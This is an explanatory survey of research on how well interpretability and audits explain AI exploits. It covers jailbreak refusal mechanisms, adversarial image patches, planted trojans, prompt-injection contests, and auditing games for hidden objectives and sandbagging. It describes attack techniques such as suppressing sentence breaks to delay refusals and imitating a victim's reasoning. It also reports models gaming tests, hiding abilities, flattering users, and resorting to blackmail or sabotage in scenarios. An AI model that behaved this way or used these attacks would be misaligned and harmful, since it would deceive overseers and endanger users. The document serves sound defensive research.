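An intervention supports the third step. When the researchers turned up a feature for making the weapon just after the model wrote the weapon's name, the model could refuse immediately. Turning up more general features for the weapon never made refusal the most likely response. So it seems to matter whether the model connects the word with making the weapon, as well as whether it recognises the word.

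The fifth step is less clear. The researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence. The model then mostly refused straight away if its attention was held fixed, but went on complying if its attention could change in response. An important part of the mechanism must therefore lie in how the model directs its attention, which the graphs don't trace. The graphs also show only which active features led to a word, so they can't explain why the features for refusal stayed inactive.

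The account did lead to something a person could use. If refusals tend to start with a new sentence, an attacker might delay them by making sentence breaks less likely. The researchers changed the prompt to do this and found it somewhat more effective, but they give an example instead of a success rate, and they were improving a jailbreak that already worked. The five steps also don't predict that replacing one word of the disguise with another that served the same purpose would make the model likely to refuse partway through its first sentence.

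Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a clearer success at prediction, although the failure it uncovered was an unnecessary refusal. The researchers traced the model's refusal of a similar prompt that disguised the weapon's name in a simpler way. The graph suggested that the refusal hardly depended on what the user wanted to do with the weapon. If so, the model should also refuse a harmless question about detecting the weapon when its name was disguised the same way. It did, but it answered the question when the name was written normally. Anyone could repeat this test without looking inside the model.

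However, the graph didn't explain why the model refused, because tracing the refusal back led to activity that the imitation network doesn't capture. Some feature labels were also misleading. A few features seemed to be specifically about making the weapon, but only because the example texts came from a narrow collection. With more varied examples, one of them also responded to usernames and computer code containing the weapon's name.

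Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. One well-explained jailbreak is therefore little evidence that the method would explain most others.

### From a network's internals to a working trick

Researchers have studied the internals of image classifiers to predict mistakes that nobody had seen the models make, and then tried to cause those mistakes.

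*Activation atlases* made this possible by turning activations into pictures. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), researchers fed a million images to InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded the activations at one random spot in each. They grouped similar activations and averaged them. For each average, a program adjusted an image until it produced matching activations in the network. The resulting picture, called a feature visualisation, gives people an idea of what the network responds to.

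The atlas for "great white shark" contained water and fins, but also something that looked like a baseball. The network seemed to confuse the ball's red stitching with a shark's open mouth (Carter, 2019). When the researchers pasted part of a picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the whale a great white shark. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that the network also appeared to use noodles to tell woks from frying pans, and that adding noodles to the corner of a picture made it mislabel the picture.

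In both cases, people predicted what would make the network fail, and they needed only an ordinary picture to make it happen. The cause of the failure is less certain. To show that the baseball's stitching matters, someone would have to compare the baseball with a plain white ball of the same size.

A convincing interpretation can be wrong. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that an adversarial image may seem to work because of a visible object when it really depends on a hidden pattern. They generated patches that made a classifier mistake bees for flies, noticed coloured circles in them, and guessed that a traffic light would have the same effect. In one photograph, adding a traffic light changed the classifier's answer from bee (55% confidence) to fly (97% confidence).

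They developed four attacks this way, and a later paper counts three of them as successful. For most of the attacks, they tried up to ten natural pictures, and the published examples are the six best results from 50 images. These results show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

The simplest recipe came from a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) showed that single neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to writing about it. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, one neuron responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can make CLIP label it a piggy bank. A handwritten note can have the same effect, as in The Decoder's example of an apple that CLIP labels an iPod.

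Someone who hears "write the name of another object on a note and put it in the picture" knows nearly everything they need to try this attack. Whether it works also depends on how people use the model. Better-worded labels made the mistakes much less common, so CLIP may sometimes recognise both the apple and the note but have no suitable label for the picture.

### How often do natural objects work?

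Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search and counted the results in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program first generates artificial patches that make a classifier mistake one kind of object for another. It then searches 265,457 candidate patches, nearly all of them natural images, for ones that produce similar activations near the end of the network. It leaves out any that already look like the target to the classifier, tests the 300 closest matches and keeps the best ten.

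The program found working patches for all nine earlier attacks of this kind on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Three of those attacks came from the activation atlas. The researchers then tried the program on thousands of new pairs of objects. The table shows how many patches caused the intended mistake in at least half of the images.

| Patches tested | Successful |
|---|---|
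| All natural patches, for 5,000 pairs of easily confused objects | 3,451 of 50,000 (6.9%) |
| The best natural patch for each of those pairs | 963 of 5,000 (19.3%) |
| Control: patches cut from pictures of the target object | 10.4% |
| Natural patches meant to turn clothing into traffic-related objects | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |

Pasting in part of the target object worked more often than using the patches from the search. But it is hardly surprising that a classifier labels an image "fly" when the image contains part of a fly. The patches from the search are more informative because they show something other than the target object. For example, cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, probably because of the photographs it was trained on.

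The counts still don't measure how well a recipe works. A person can describe ten successful patches as "cats", but the table counts only the patches that the program chose. For the execution test, people would have to pick new pictures of cats from the description alone. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), a later version of this research, also tests such tools on planted triggers, where the right answer is known.

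### Recipe, defence, both or neither

| Case | Evidence about the mechanism | Did it yield a recipe? | Did it yield a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's channels | Correlation | No; the recipe came from game records | No; the developers retrained on ring positions |
| Attention hijacking | Intervention, plus a correlation with universality | No, though it improved the automated search | Yes, against existing suffixes |
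| Refusal direction | Intervention | No | Partly; researchers can use it to strengthen refusals |
| Concept vectors | Correlation for the shifts, intervention for the push | No | Partly, on two of three models |
| Disguised request | Intervention | Partly; it improved an existing jailbreak | None tested |
| Unnecessary refusal | Prediction from a graph, confirmed on new prompts | Yes | None tested |
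| Objects and writing in images | Prediction from internals, confirmed on images | Yes | Not for these tricks |

Developers can use a mechanism without knowing which inputs trigger it, because they can change the model's activations directly. Someone outside the company can only choose the input, so knowing that a suffix dominates attention at the last few tokens is little help unless they also know which words produce that effect.

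The image studies could bridge that gap because feature visualisation turns activity into a picture, so people can look for an object that resembles it. Gibberish suffixes have no obvious equivalent. Casper and colleagues suggested in 2022 a similar search for ordinary phrases that produce the same activations in a language model as an artificial attack. If the search found some, researchers could ask people to describe what the phrases have in common and write new ones, to test whether knowing the mechanism had given them a recipe.

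## How often do people name the right cause when it is known?

People name the right cause anywhere from almost never to about three-quarters of the time, depending on the kind of fault and the help they get. Researchers can measure this only when the cause is already known, which is rare for a natural exploit. For example, Wu's explanation of why KataGo misjudges rings remains unproven.

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know its cause. They choose a trigger and train the model to fail whenever the trigger appears. Security researchers call this kind of fault a trojan or a backdoor. Other people then study the model and say what they think the trigger is.

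Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* warns that planting tends to tie a trigger very strongly to its effect. Finding planted triggers is therefore only a basic test of a method.

### Picking the trigger from eight options

The researchers behind *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* planted 12 triggers in an image classifier with 1,000 possible labels. They used four triggers of each type:

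- **Patches** are small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles** change the look of the whole image, so that it seems to consist of jaguar fur or wood grain.
- **Natural objects** are things that happen to be in the photograph. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

To plant a patch or a style, the researchers altered one training image in 3,000 and gave it the wrong label. For the objects, they relabelled about one image in 1,500 without altering it. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

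Nine tools then generated or selected pictures meant to show what pushes the network towards each wrong label. The researchers split 1,000 people into ten equal groups. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the last group saw pictures from all nine. For each trigger, people chose from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Tool | Correct answers |
|---|---|
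| Feature visualisation, Fourier version, neurons inside the network | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier version, output neuron | 12% |
| TABOR, a method designed to recover planted triggers | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, pattern-network version, neurons inside the network | 24% |
| Adversarial patches | 30% |
| Feature visualisation, pattern-network version, output neuron | 37% |
| SNAFUE, the search for natural images behind the automated copy/paste attacks | 39% |
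| Patches from an image generator retrained to fool the classifier | 42% |
| Patches from an image generator with altered internal activity | 47% |
| All nine together | 49% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger had guessed at random, the share who did recognise it with all nine tools would be

(49 − 12.5) / (100 − 12.5) ≈ 42%

The type of trigger affected accuracy more than the tool did. The group that saw everything identified object triggers 81% of the time, patch triggers 58% and style triggers only 8%. Guessing would have done better than 8%, so the pictures probably led people to wrong options.

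People were better at naming the object triggers than the style triggers, even though the styles worked more reliably. Styles fooled the network in 82–100% of test images, compared with 31–43% for objects, so an attacker would prefer styles.

People also could not have known in advance which tool to trust. The two methods that use an image generator are closely related, yet 98% of people identified the fork with the first and 1% with the second. For the strawberry patch, 10% succeeded with the first and 69% with the second.

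The researchers also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network. These tools had an advantage because they worked on images that already contained the patch. Most still struggled to beat a simple program that finds edges. Only one, which covers parts of the image and measures how the network's output changes, beat it consistently.

### Guessing without a list

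In a follow-up competition, entrants tried to identify four additional triggers, all natural objects, that the researchers had kept secret. They had no options to choose from, but they knew which wrong label each trigger produced and could use any method to find it. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that five entries made 20 guesses in total and got 15 right. Two entries found all four triggers, two found three, and one found a single trigger.

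Some of the wrong guesses are informative. One trigger, a carrot, made the network answer "drum", but two entries guessed a barrel and a basket, which look something like drums. Another, a potted plant, made it answer "punching bag", and one entry guessed boxing gloves. The network may well associate the guessed objects with those labels for ordinary reasons. If so, the entrants had found something that influences the network, but not the fault they were looking for.

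Both of the entries that found all four triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. One tested a long list of words and kept those that affected the faulty network more than the clean one. The other looked for labels that only the faulty network confused. Having a clean network is a large advantage, but none is available for most natural exploits. For example, no version of KataGo is known to be free of the weakness with rings, so nobody can make the same comparison there.

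The competition also asked for new tools to beat the earlier record of 49% on the original 12 triggers. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, one of the four successful entries set a new record. Together, the original study and the competition have helped people find every patch and object, but styles are still hard to identify. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may depict styles badly, or that styles may be too hard for untrained people to recognise in any picture.

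### Strings that work but are not the trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 set a similar problem for language models, and the results were much worse. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model. Each trigger was a piece of text that made the model write one of 100 harmful strings, called payloads, and each payload had ten triggers. Entrants received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. They also had the full model and a copy from before the triggers were planted. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller of the two models and 121 for the larger.

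The organisers scored each entry in two ways. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it read the submitted strings. The other, called recall, measured how closely those strings resembled the true triggers:

recall for one payload = average over its true triggers y of [ max over submitted strings x of BLEU(x, y) ]

BLEU measures how much two texts overlap in short runs of words, on a scale from 0 to 1. A recall of 17% therefore means that the best submitted strings shared a few words with the true triggers, not that an entrant found 17% of the triggers.

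*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning scores for the smaller model were 98.7% for producing the payloads and 16.7% for recall. Random sentences of a similar kind would have had a recall of 14–17%, so the winners could make the model write almost any payload but had learned next to nothing about the triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won that track, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that no participant identified the intended triggers.

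They also found a likely reason. Their search looked for strings that made the payload more probable, just as a jailbreak search looks for strings that make a compliant opening more probable. If they started the search at a true trigger and nothing nearby worked better, it should have stayed there, but it did so for only about 33% of the triggers they tried. From the rest, it moved to other strings that produced the payload more strongly. In an earlier version of the model, it stayed for only 5.5%. The search's goal doesn't favor the true trigger over other strings that produce the payload, and the team's attempts to change that goal didn't help.

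An exploit can therefore work without revealing the cause of the fault. Each string made the model write the payload, but a person who studied the strings could not have predicted which sentences the organisers had planted. The same may be true of a jailbreak suffix. If many unrelated strings have the same effect, explaining one may reveal little about the weakness they share.

The contest's scoring is harsh because BLEU rewards exact words and gives little credit for paraphrasing a trigger. People were also never asked to look at the strings. Showing people the winning strings and eight candidate sentences would make the results easier to compare with those for images.

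In other ways the entrants' task was easier than it would be in practice, because they had the list of payloads, a sample of triggers and the original model. Straznickas and colleagues point out that someone who receives a tampered model would probably have none of these. They think it is much easier to detect that a model has a planted fault than to reconstruct the trigger.

Several other competitions have set the easier task of detecting or removing planted faults. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists 27 such tasks, which the US standards agency NIST ran between 2020 and 2024. The paper's own competition asked entrants to find the triggers, but in models that forecast time series. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the 2023 result as a reason to doubt that current methods can reconstruct triggers.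 It suggests that the gap between producing a payload and finding its trigger will widen in larger models, though nobody has confirmed this.

### People searching for a hidden objective

People have done better at finding faults that affect a model's general behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated scorers used in training, even where those scorers had known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data.

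With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The task differed in an important way from the Trojan Detection Challenge, where a planted sentence affected the model only when somebody typed it. A hidden objective shows up in many of a model's answers, so the teams could form a theory from one answer and test it on the next.

People did worse than chance in another audit, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team looking for models that hid their abilities judged only one of five models correctly at first and two of five later.

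### Automated auditors

People who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, so researchers have started using language models as auditors. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an automated agent that solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%, compared with three in four for human teams.

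*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and has been trained not to admit it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if another language model judges that any guess describes the behaviour.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool had the model continue many pieces of plain text, written by a second language model, instead of answering in a chat. The gain disappeared when the auditor had to write the texts itself, mainly because it seldom used the tool.

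These figures are hard to interpret because the auditor gets ten guesses. An auditor that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time. This auditor didn't know the list, so its chance rate must be lower, but it isn't zero. Flattery, for example, is a well-known fault of language models, so an auditor might include it in every set of guesses. Asking the auditor for ten guesses before it has seen the model would give a fair baseline.

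Success rates also varied widely between the behaviours included in the averages. Using only conversation, the auditor identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

### Having the evidence but missing the cause

In several cases, the auditor had the evidence and still named the wrong cause. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. A tool for inspecting the model's internals showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests. In response, the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but auditors mistook it for flattery.

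Looking inside a model helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by talking to the model, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's activity into labelled features. With either of two tools that didn't look inside the model, the auditor found it in 15 of 16. On the models that had learned most thoroughly to hide their behaviour, tools that look inside made the auditor slightly worse on average.

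*How to train your model organism* (2026) found similarly mixed results in medical models with planted biases. All three tools that look inside the model helped an automated auditor find racial bias. But one of them, which alters the model's activity, lowered the share of successful audits for age bias by 21 percentage points.

Some of the successful audits may depend on the model's ability to describe its own fault. Some models in AuditBench learned their behaviours from documents that described the behaviour, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Those that learned from documents disclosed their behaviours more readily and were easier to audit. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations. In *How to train your model organism*, the auditor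 also did better with models that stated their bias more often (correlation 0.79).

A natural exploit comes with no such description. Nobody trained KataGo on a description of its trouble with rings, and it couldn't have repeated one. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their training changed the models narrowly, which may make the behaviours easier to find than faults that develop gradually. The higher success rates are therefore probably too optimistic for natural exploits.

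### Can people guess what a classifier will answer?

Other studies show people an image that fools a classifier and ask them to guess the classifier's answer. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, used images that classifiers confidently label, though many look like abstract patterns or static. When people chose between the classifier's label and a random alternative, they picked the classifier's label about 74% of the time. People did better than chance in all eight experiments, which covered five sets of images.

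Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these results in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* and ran five experiments of their own. They found that people agreed with classifiers much less than it had seemed, and that agreement depended on the images and the answer options. With 48 labels to choose from, Zhou and Firestone's participants had agreed with the classifier only about 10% of the time. Guessing would give 2%, so most participants could beat chance despite this low agreement. For images made with some well-known methods, Dujmović and colleagues found no agreement.

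The options matter because a vague resemblance can be enough to rule out a bad alternative. Someone who sees only a few yellow stripes can choose "school bus" over "whale", but might never think of a bus without the options. The test with eight options has the same problem, so 49% is probably higher than the share of people who could have named those triggers unprompted.

### Causes that people cannot see

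Some failures may have a cause that nobody could name by looking. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers rely on patterns that really do help them to label ordinary photographs but are invisible to people. Take a task with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f that assigns a number to each image x. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the right class:

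E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ from a set of very small ones:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the class in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small for people to notice.

To test whether such features exist, the researchers took small photographs from ten classes. They altered each one slightly so that a classifier mistook it for the next class on the list, then gave it that wrong label. To a person, every altered photograph looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It was right about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Learning from the visible content of the training photographs would have led it to the wrong answers, so it must have learned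 from the invisible changes.

This is compatible with Zhou and Firestone, because some attacks leave visible traces that people can interpret and others use patterns that people can't see. An attack can also do both, so the object that people recognise in an adversarial image may not be what fools the classifier.

The researchers chose all 12 triggers in the eight-option test to be things that people can easily recognise, so the 49% success rate applies to faults whose cause has a name. Nobody knows beforehand whether the cause of a natural exploit has a name.

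### Success rates by task

Only some of these tasks have a known chance rate. The row on producing payloads is there for comparison, since that task doesn't require anyone to name a cause.

| Task | Success | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a planted image trigger from eight options, best single tool | 47% | 12.5% |
| The same, with all nine tools | 49% (objects 81%, patches 58%, styles 8%) | 12.5% |
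| Name a secret object trigger without options | 15 of 20 guesses | Not measured; very low |
| Make a language model write a planted payload | 98.7% match with the payload | Not measured; very low |
| Recover the text triggers for those payloads | 16.7% word overlap; no trigger identified | 14–17% word overlap |
| Find a hidden objective, teams of people | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |
| Find the same objective, automated auditor | 13% of single runs; 42% with many runs combined | Not measured |
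| Identify one of 14 hidden behaviours, automated auditor with ten guesses | 35.5% by conversation; 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured; above zero |
| Guess a classifier's label for an adversarial image, two options | About 74% | 50% |
| The same, with 48 options | About 10% | 2% |

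## What can an auditor conclude from readable and unreadable exploits?

An auditor who has only an unreadable exploit, such as a working string or a winning program, can tell that the system fails, but not how widely. If the exploit is readable, the auditor can also tell what kind of input causes the failure and what sort of person could cause it. Neither kind of exploit rules out other failures.

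### What one exploit supports

Suppose a search finds a gibberish suffix that works on 30 of 100 test requests. The auditor knows that the model fails on those 30 requests with that suffix, but not how many other suffixes would work or whether a person could write one. If someone shows that the suffix works because of its odd formatting, the auditor can make a claim about all requests in that format and test it on new ones.

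Knowing the cause also helps when the system changes. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, point out that when a stored attack stops working after an update, testers can't tell whether the weakness has gone or the attack no longer fits. Their program attacks coding agents and stores explanations instead. Before it writes an attack, it has to state why the attack should work and what evidence would prove that wrong. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, and only if

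(confirmations + 1) / (tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four tests are enough (4/6 ≈ 0.67), but three in five are not (4/7 ≈ 0.57). Attacks built from these explanations succeeded on 47.0% of new cases with one attempt each, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method.

One experiment shows why an attack's success rate during the search is a poor guide to how well it works on new cases. Removing the part of the program that regularly criticises its explanations barely lowered success during the search, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new cases by almost 18 percentage points. Language models read these explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could use them.

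An auditor can conclude even less from a failed search. *The Attacker Moves Second* says that the most a test of a defence can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The simple attacker that failed in all 50 attempts on GPT-5.4's web browsing could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%. That limit applies only to that attacker, and a stronger one might succeed much more often.

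### Failures that an audit leaves out

Auditors who report only the exploits they can explain will undercount failures, and they may leave out the worst ones. In the experiment with planted image triggers, people could usually name the triggers that were objects but hardly ever those that were styles, and the style triggers fooled the network far more reliably. A report listing only the triggers that people could name would have covered mostly the weaker ones.

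We can measure that gap because the researchers planted the triggers. The same is true of auditing games, such as the one in which Anthropic had four teams look for a planted objective. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows the total number of failures, so auditors can't say what share they have missed.

Reporting only machine success rates creates a different problem, because they can overstate or understate what ordinary users can do. For example, the gift attack on KataGo usually won when a machine played it, but Pelrine never got it to work at the same setting. In other cases, people succeed without a machine's help. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people tried to draw harmful behaviour from a language model in sessions of about 45 minutes, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. Their prompts averaged 17 words, though an attempt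 usually took several exchanges.

Red teams may be prone to both errors. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people who red-team generative AI. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, so they may have missed failures that only a machine would find. Few used research about users to decide which harms to look for. Automated tools have improved a great deal since then, so the finding about them may be out of date.

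### People against machines

*The Attacker Moves Second* compared people with a search program on 29 scenarios, each combining a model with a defence against prompt injection. More than 500 people entered its contest, though most didn't try every scenario. At least one person succeeded in each scenario. The search program, which used a language model to suggest changes to its attacks, succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

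This compares hundreds of people with a single run of one program, and according to the paper, results varied a lot between runs. A comparison with individuals is much closer. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The contest gave higher scores for shorter attacks, so people weren't trying only to succeed.

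By July 2026 a trained attacker had moved well ahead of people on a different set of scenarios. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios copied a contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

The gap may partly reflect how the comparison worked. In their paper on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues describe taking scenarios that contained human-written attacks and replacing those attacks with new ones. If the 13% comes from replaying the originals, people had no chance to revise their attacks against the copied scenarios, whereas GPT-Red could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without testing it, and much better when it could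 query the target. So feedback explains some of the machines' advantage, and GPT-Red's further lead over GPT-5.5 suggests that training matters too.

The original contest shows how uneven human skill is. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One participant wrote all 63 successful versions of a single template, and together these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The average rate therefore understates what the best attackers can do. It may also be a poor estimate for ordinary users, who haven't chosen to enter a hacking contest and can't see the details contestants were given.

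That 3.2% is a share of attempts, so it can't be compared with the 13% of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 3.2% and k = 50, the chance of at least one success is about 80%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows how much the number of tries can change the result. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such mismatches to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things, which requires specifying who the attacker is, what the attacker wants and what counts as success.

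### Did people and machines find the same weaknesses?

People and machines have independently found at least one of the same weaknesses. GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the victim's reasoning, so the victim treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. The same strategy had the highest success rate of the 27 that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the human contest.

But only 4.3% of the contestants' attempts that used this strategy succeeded, not much more than the 3.2% for all attempts, while OpenAI reports that attacks of this type from an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The two tests used different kinds of injection and different targets, so the gap doesn't measure skill. Still, an auditor who reports only that a model is vulnerable to imitated reasoning tells readers little about how often an attack will work.

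The evidence on whether machines find anything new is mixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that its search program tried many disguises and formats, but none that seemed completely new. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning used some strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were or how it decided they were new.

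A better comparison would check which cases each side can break. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Render Before Reading*, which tests a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking a simulated banking assistant, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers also ran two automated attackers, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that used a language model to revise its attacks. Each case paired a user's task with an attacker's goal and counted as broken if any attack worked. The table shows the share of cases broken by the experts' attacks alone and by the experts' and automated attacks combined.

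| Victim | Text, people | Text, people and machines | Image, people | Image, people and machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% | 21.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

On GPT-5.4 mini, the machines broke many cases that the experts had missed, so an audit by people alone would have reported a little over half of the known failures with ordinary text. On Haiku, the experts had already broken nearly every text case, so the machines could add almost nothing.

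For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the machine-discovered attacks seem to have added nothing to the experts' attacks. But the reinforcement-learning attacker was trained on other models, including Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini, and the researchers only replayed its attacks on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. An attacker trained against those two models might have found more. The paper reports 42 cases for the experts alone and 45 for the combined attacks, so very small differences in the table mean little.

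Two exploits can break the same case through different weaknesses. A person might persuade the assistant that a payment is routine, while a machine gets the same payment approved with an odd arrangement of symbols. Fixing one weakness might not fix the other.

The overlap can also help estimate how many failures both sides missed. Suppose people find 20 failures, a machine finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The machine has found 12 of the people's 20, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all failures, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. The two lists together contain 32, so about eight remain unknown. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the machine is as likely to find a failure that people missed as one they found. In practice both probably find the easy ones, so the true total is likely to be higher.

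People and machines can also search together. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 participants worked with attacks that a program had proposed. Some of the program's unrealistic suggestions gave them ideas they would not have had themselves. When an audit works this way, the report should describe what the people and the machine each contributed, since it makes little sense to label each failure "human" or "machine".

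### What 14 wins in 15 games can show

*Human games* records that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the program JBXKata005. His observed win rate is 93%, but a player with a somewhat lower or higher true rate could easily have had the same result. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its lower end is the rate p at which 14 or more wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

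15p¹⁴(1 − p) + p¹⁵ = 0.025

The first term is the chance of exactly 14 wins and the second is the chance of 15. Solving for p gives a lower end of about 68%. The upper end is the win rate at which 14 or fewer wins would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − p¹⁵ = 0.025 puts it at about 99.8%. The same method gives a range of about 30% to 93% for his six wins in nine games against Leela Zero.

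These intervals assume that Pelrine's chance of winning was the same in every game, and they apply only to him. More games would narrow his interval but give no information about other people. We have only one success from one person to estimate what share of similar experts could learn the attack, and the same method gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

To draw conclusions about other people, an auditor has to test several of them, along with untaught players who have had the same amount of practice. Suppose each person plays one test game, and 12 of 20 taught players win but only 1 of 20 untaught players does. The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 27 to 74 points. That would be good evidence that the recipe helps, though how much it helps would remain uncertain. With five players in each group, three wins against none would give an interval of about 3 to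 88 points, which is too wide to be much use.

Having each of the 20 players play ten games would measure each player's ability better, but the sample size would still be 20, not 200. The unit of analysis has to be the player, because otherwise one talented person could supply most of the wins.

A third group could study the machine's games without the written recipe, as Pelrine did. If this group won and the group with the recipe didn't, the recipe would be missing something that people can learn from examples. The auditor could then say that people can learn the exploit but nobody has managed to write it down.

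### Repairs that fix only the named cases

Once an audit has identified a failure, developers can train on similar cases until the test no longer detects it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that result can be. It studies a failure that people had found by writing scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

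The researchers trained the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which it behaved well, and its rate of misbehaviour fell to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data. But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

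The low score was real, but it was no longer strong evidence of how the model behaved in general, so an auditor who reran only the original test would have reported a success. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can reduce "our ability to detect misalignment" without doing much to reduce the misalignment itself.

Training on less similar examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, achieved the same improvement on the original test with about 1/28 of the data. The model also did better on a broader audit. The cases found in an audit may therefore be the wrong ones to train on when the fault is this general. The researchers think training directly on those cases is sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one jailbreak.

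Knowing what makes an attack possible can also lead to a better fix. Mao and colleagues wrote patches for the conditions identified in their stored explanations, such as an agent failing to check who requested a change. On one benchmark, the patches lowered the attack success rate by 41 percentage points and did 14 points better on average than the best general-purpose defence.

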